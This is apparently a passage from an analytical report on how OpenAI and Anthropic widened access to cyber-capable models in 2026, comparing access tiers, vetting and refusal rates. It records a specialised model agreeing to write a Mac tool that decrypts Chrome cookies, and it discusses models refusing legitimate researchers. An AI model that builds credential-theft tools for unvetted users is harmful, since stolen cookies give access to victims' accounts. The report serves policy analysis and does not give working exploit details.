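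The new tiers left most of those refusals in place for Blue users. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models carried out advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits or getting around a login. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them. With Blue access it completed only 2.0%, because Blue removes the separate filters but the model still refuses many requests itself. The new GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%, compared with 57.3% for GPT-5.5-Cyber. The test used the kinds of requests that OpenAI reserves for Red, so Blue would score much higher on a test of everyday defence.

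The August models differed mostly in permissions. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than Sol at turning known flaws into exploits on ExploitGym, but Sol did better under ExploitBench's standard conditions and in a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities.

One of OpenAI's examples shows how far the permissions had widened. A user asks for a Mac program that gets around the system's password store and decrypts the cookies saved by Chrome. Testers and thieves could both use such a program, because a stolen cookie can let someone into an account without a password. In May, OpenAI had said that its safeguards would stop everyone with trusted access from stealing credentials, and GPT-5.5-Cyber refuses the request. GPT-5.6-Cyber agrees to it.

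OpenAI was more careful with its next model, GPT-6 Astra. It delayed the release in early August after tests showed that the model had reached "Critical" hacking ability, the level above "High" in its Preparedness Framework. The Next Web pointed out that the framework covers capability, not who should get access. OpenAI therefore had to decide on access case by case, as Anthropic had with Mythos Preview.

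OpenAI first gave full use of Astra's security skills to a small group of "alpha testers" who protect critical infrastructure, including the US government and some companies already in the programme, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI wrote before the launch that access through Daybreak Blue would follow, but it had not by late November. The company's help page, which has the list of current access levels, showed that Blue users got the same safeguards on Astra as the general public.

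| Model | General public | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with a separate approval |

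Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan, pass an identity check and own a hardware security key. After approval, users or their administrators still have to switch Daybreak on. OpenAI now lists exploit development under Red, which is for approved businesses. In May, an individual with trusted access could get GPT-5.5 to write an exploit for a published flaw. If OpenAI applies its list strictly, independent researchers have lost some of the access they had.

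OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on November 5, at first to a small number of approved customers because of fears of misuse (Shao (2026), *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*). According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set. That should reduce accidents in which the model attacks the wrong system, but it does not help if the user had no right to test the system.

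### April and December compared

The table covers access with reduced safeguards, and for Anthropic in April it covers Mythos Preview.

| | Anthropic, April | Anthropic, December | OpenAI, April | OpenAI, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Open-source maintainers; Anthropic chose the other participants | Individuals and organisations; organisations only for the upper two tiers | Individuals and organisations | Individuals and organisations for Blue; organisations only for Red |
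| Who decides | Anthropic, though the White House objected to an expansion | Anthropic, with the US government for the top tier | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| What the company verifies | Unknown | Identity or business registration, type of work, security controls; skill for the upper tiers | Identity of individuals; full checks on organisations unknown | Identity and hardware key for individuals; organisation, intended use and security for others |
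| What is always blocked | Nothing automatically; Anthropic monitored use | Mass destruction, denial of service, physical damage, extortion, election interference, stated malicious intent | By May, credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on third parties | Full list unknown; the rules forbid malicious or unauthorised use |
| How many have access | About 50 organisations; number of people unknown | Unknown; Glasswing had about 200 members in June | A few hundred users of GPT-5.4-Cyber at first; total unknown | Unknown; in September, thousands of people in 2,000 organisations and workspaces |

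The two companies' procedures have converged, mostly because Anthropic adopted the open applications and tiers that OpenAI already had. OpenAI has also moved towards Anthropic by releasing its strongest security models to a small group first.

The two companies now differ most over access to their newest models. An individual with Defense Access can use Mythos 5.2 with fewer safeguards for defensive work, while an individual with Daybreak Blue must use an older OpenAI model to get fewer refusals. OpenAI mentions defence and law enforcement organisations among its users. Anthropic is wary of companies that mainly serve such organisations, although government red teams can apply for access.

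### Why the rules changed

Access may have widened because safeguards improved, rivals caught up, or customers and governments applied pressure, but none of these explains every change.

Better safeguards explain why Anthropic began to supply Mythos 5 through other products in August, since users of those products cannot instruct the model. If Amodei's account is accurate, doubts about safeguards also explain the November pause. Better safeguards explain the CVP less well, because the programme loosens the filters for people who pass its checks. Its improvements were in vetting and account security. OpenAI's Red tier also depends on knowing the customer.

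The timing is consistent with the idea that Anthropic widened access because rivals' closed models were catching up. GPT-5.6 had passed Mythos Preview on ExploitBench by July, and Anthropic widened access to its Mythos models in August and October. Open-weight models cannot have had the same effect, because none was comparable to Mythos 5 until Kimi K3.1 Pro's files appeared on November 4, four weeks after the new CVP tiers. Anthropic may have acted because it expected such a model, as it had forecast in June.

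If rivals were the main reason for the looser rules, both companies should have widened access to older models and kept the newest restricted. OpenAI did this, although a company worried only about capability would have done the same. Anthropic instead includes its newest Mythos model in even its lowest tier. On November 5, a day after Kimi K3.1 Pro became freely available, OpenAI still limited GPT-6 Cyber to a few customers, so it evidently did not see the spread of strong models as sufficient reason to release a stronger one more widely.

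Government pressure best explains the limits on the highest level of access in Anthropic's programme. Officials objected to one expansion, took part in talks before the next and now help to review Specialized applications. Trump's executive order on voluntary reviews cannot have caused the June expansion, because, as Greg Otto of CyberScoop noted, he signed it hours after Anthropic's announcement. Government pressure also doesn't explain why a freelance researcher can get Defense Access, for which Anthropic describes no government role.

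Customer complaints are a more likely reason for that. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.6-Cyber was a response to security researchers whose requests the earlier model kept refusing. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that frustrated users complained when OpenAI released Astra in stages, and that Altman apologised. Anthropic also had a queue of organisations asking for Mythos, and it offers the CVP only to paying customers. But a company that only wanted to help more defenders would have made many of the same changes, so these facts do not prove a commercial motive.

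The November announcement looks like evidence against such a motive, because delaying products normally costs money. However, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. Investors may have valued the company's caution, but it is unclear whether Anthropic expected them to. How the pause ends will be better evidence. If Anthropic publishes tests showing that its filters have improved before it resumes releases, that will support Amodei's explanation. If it resumes soon after a competitor's launch without publishing such tests, competition will look like the more important reason.
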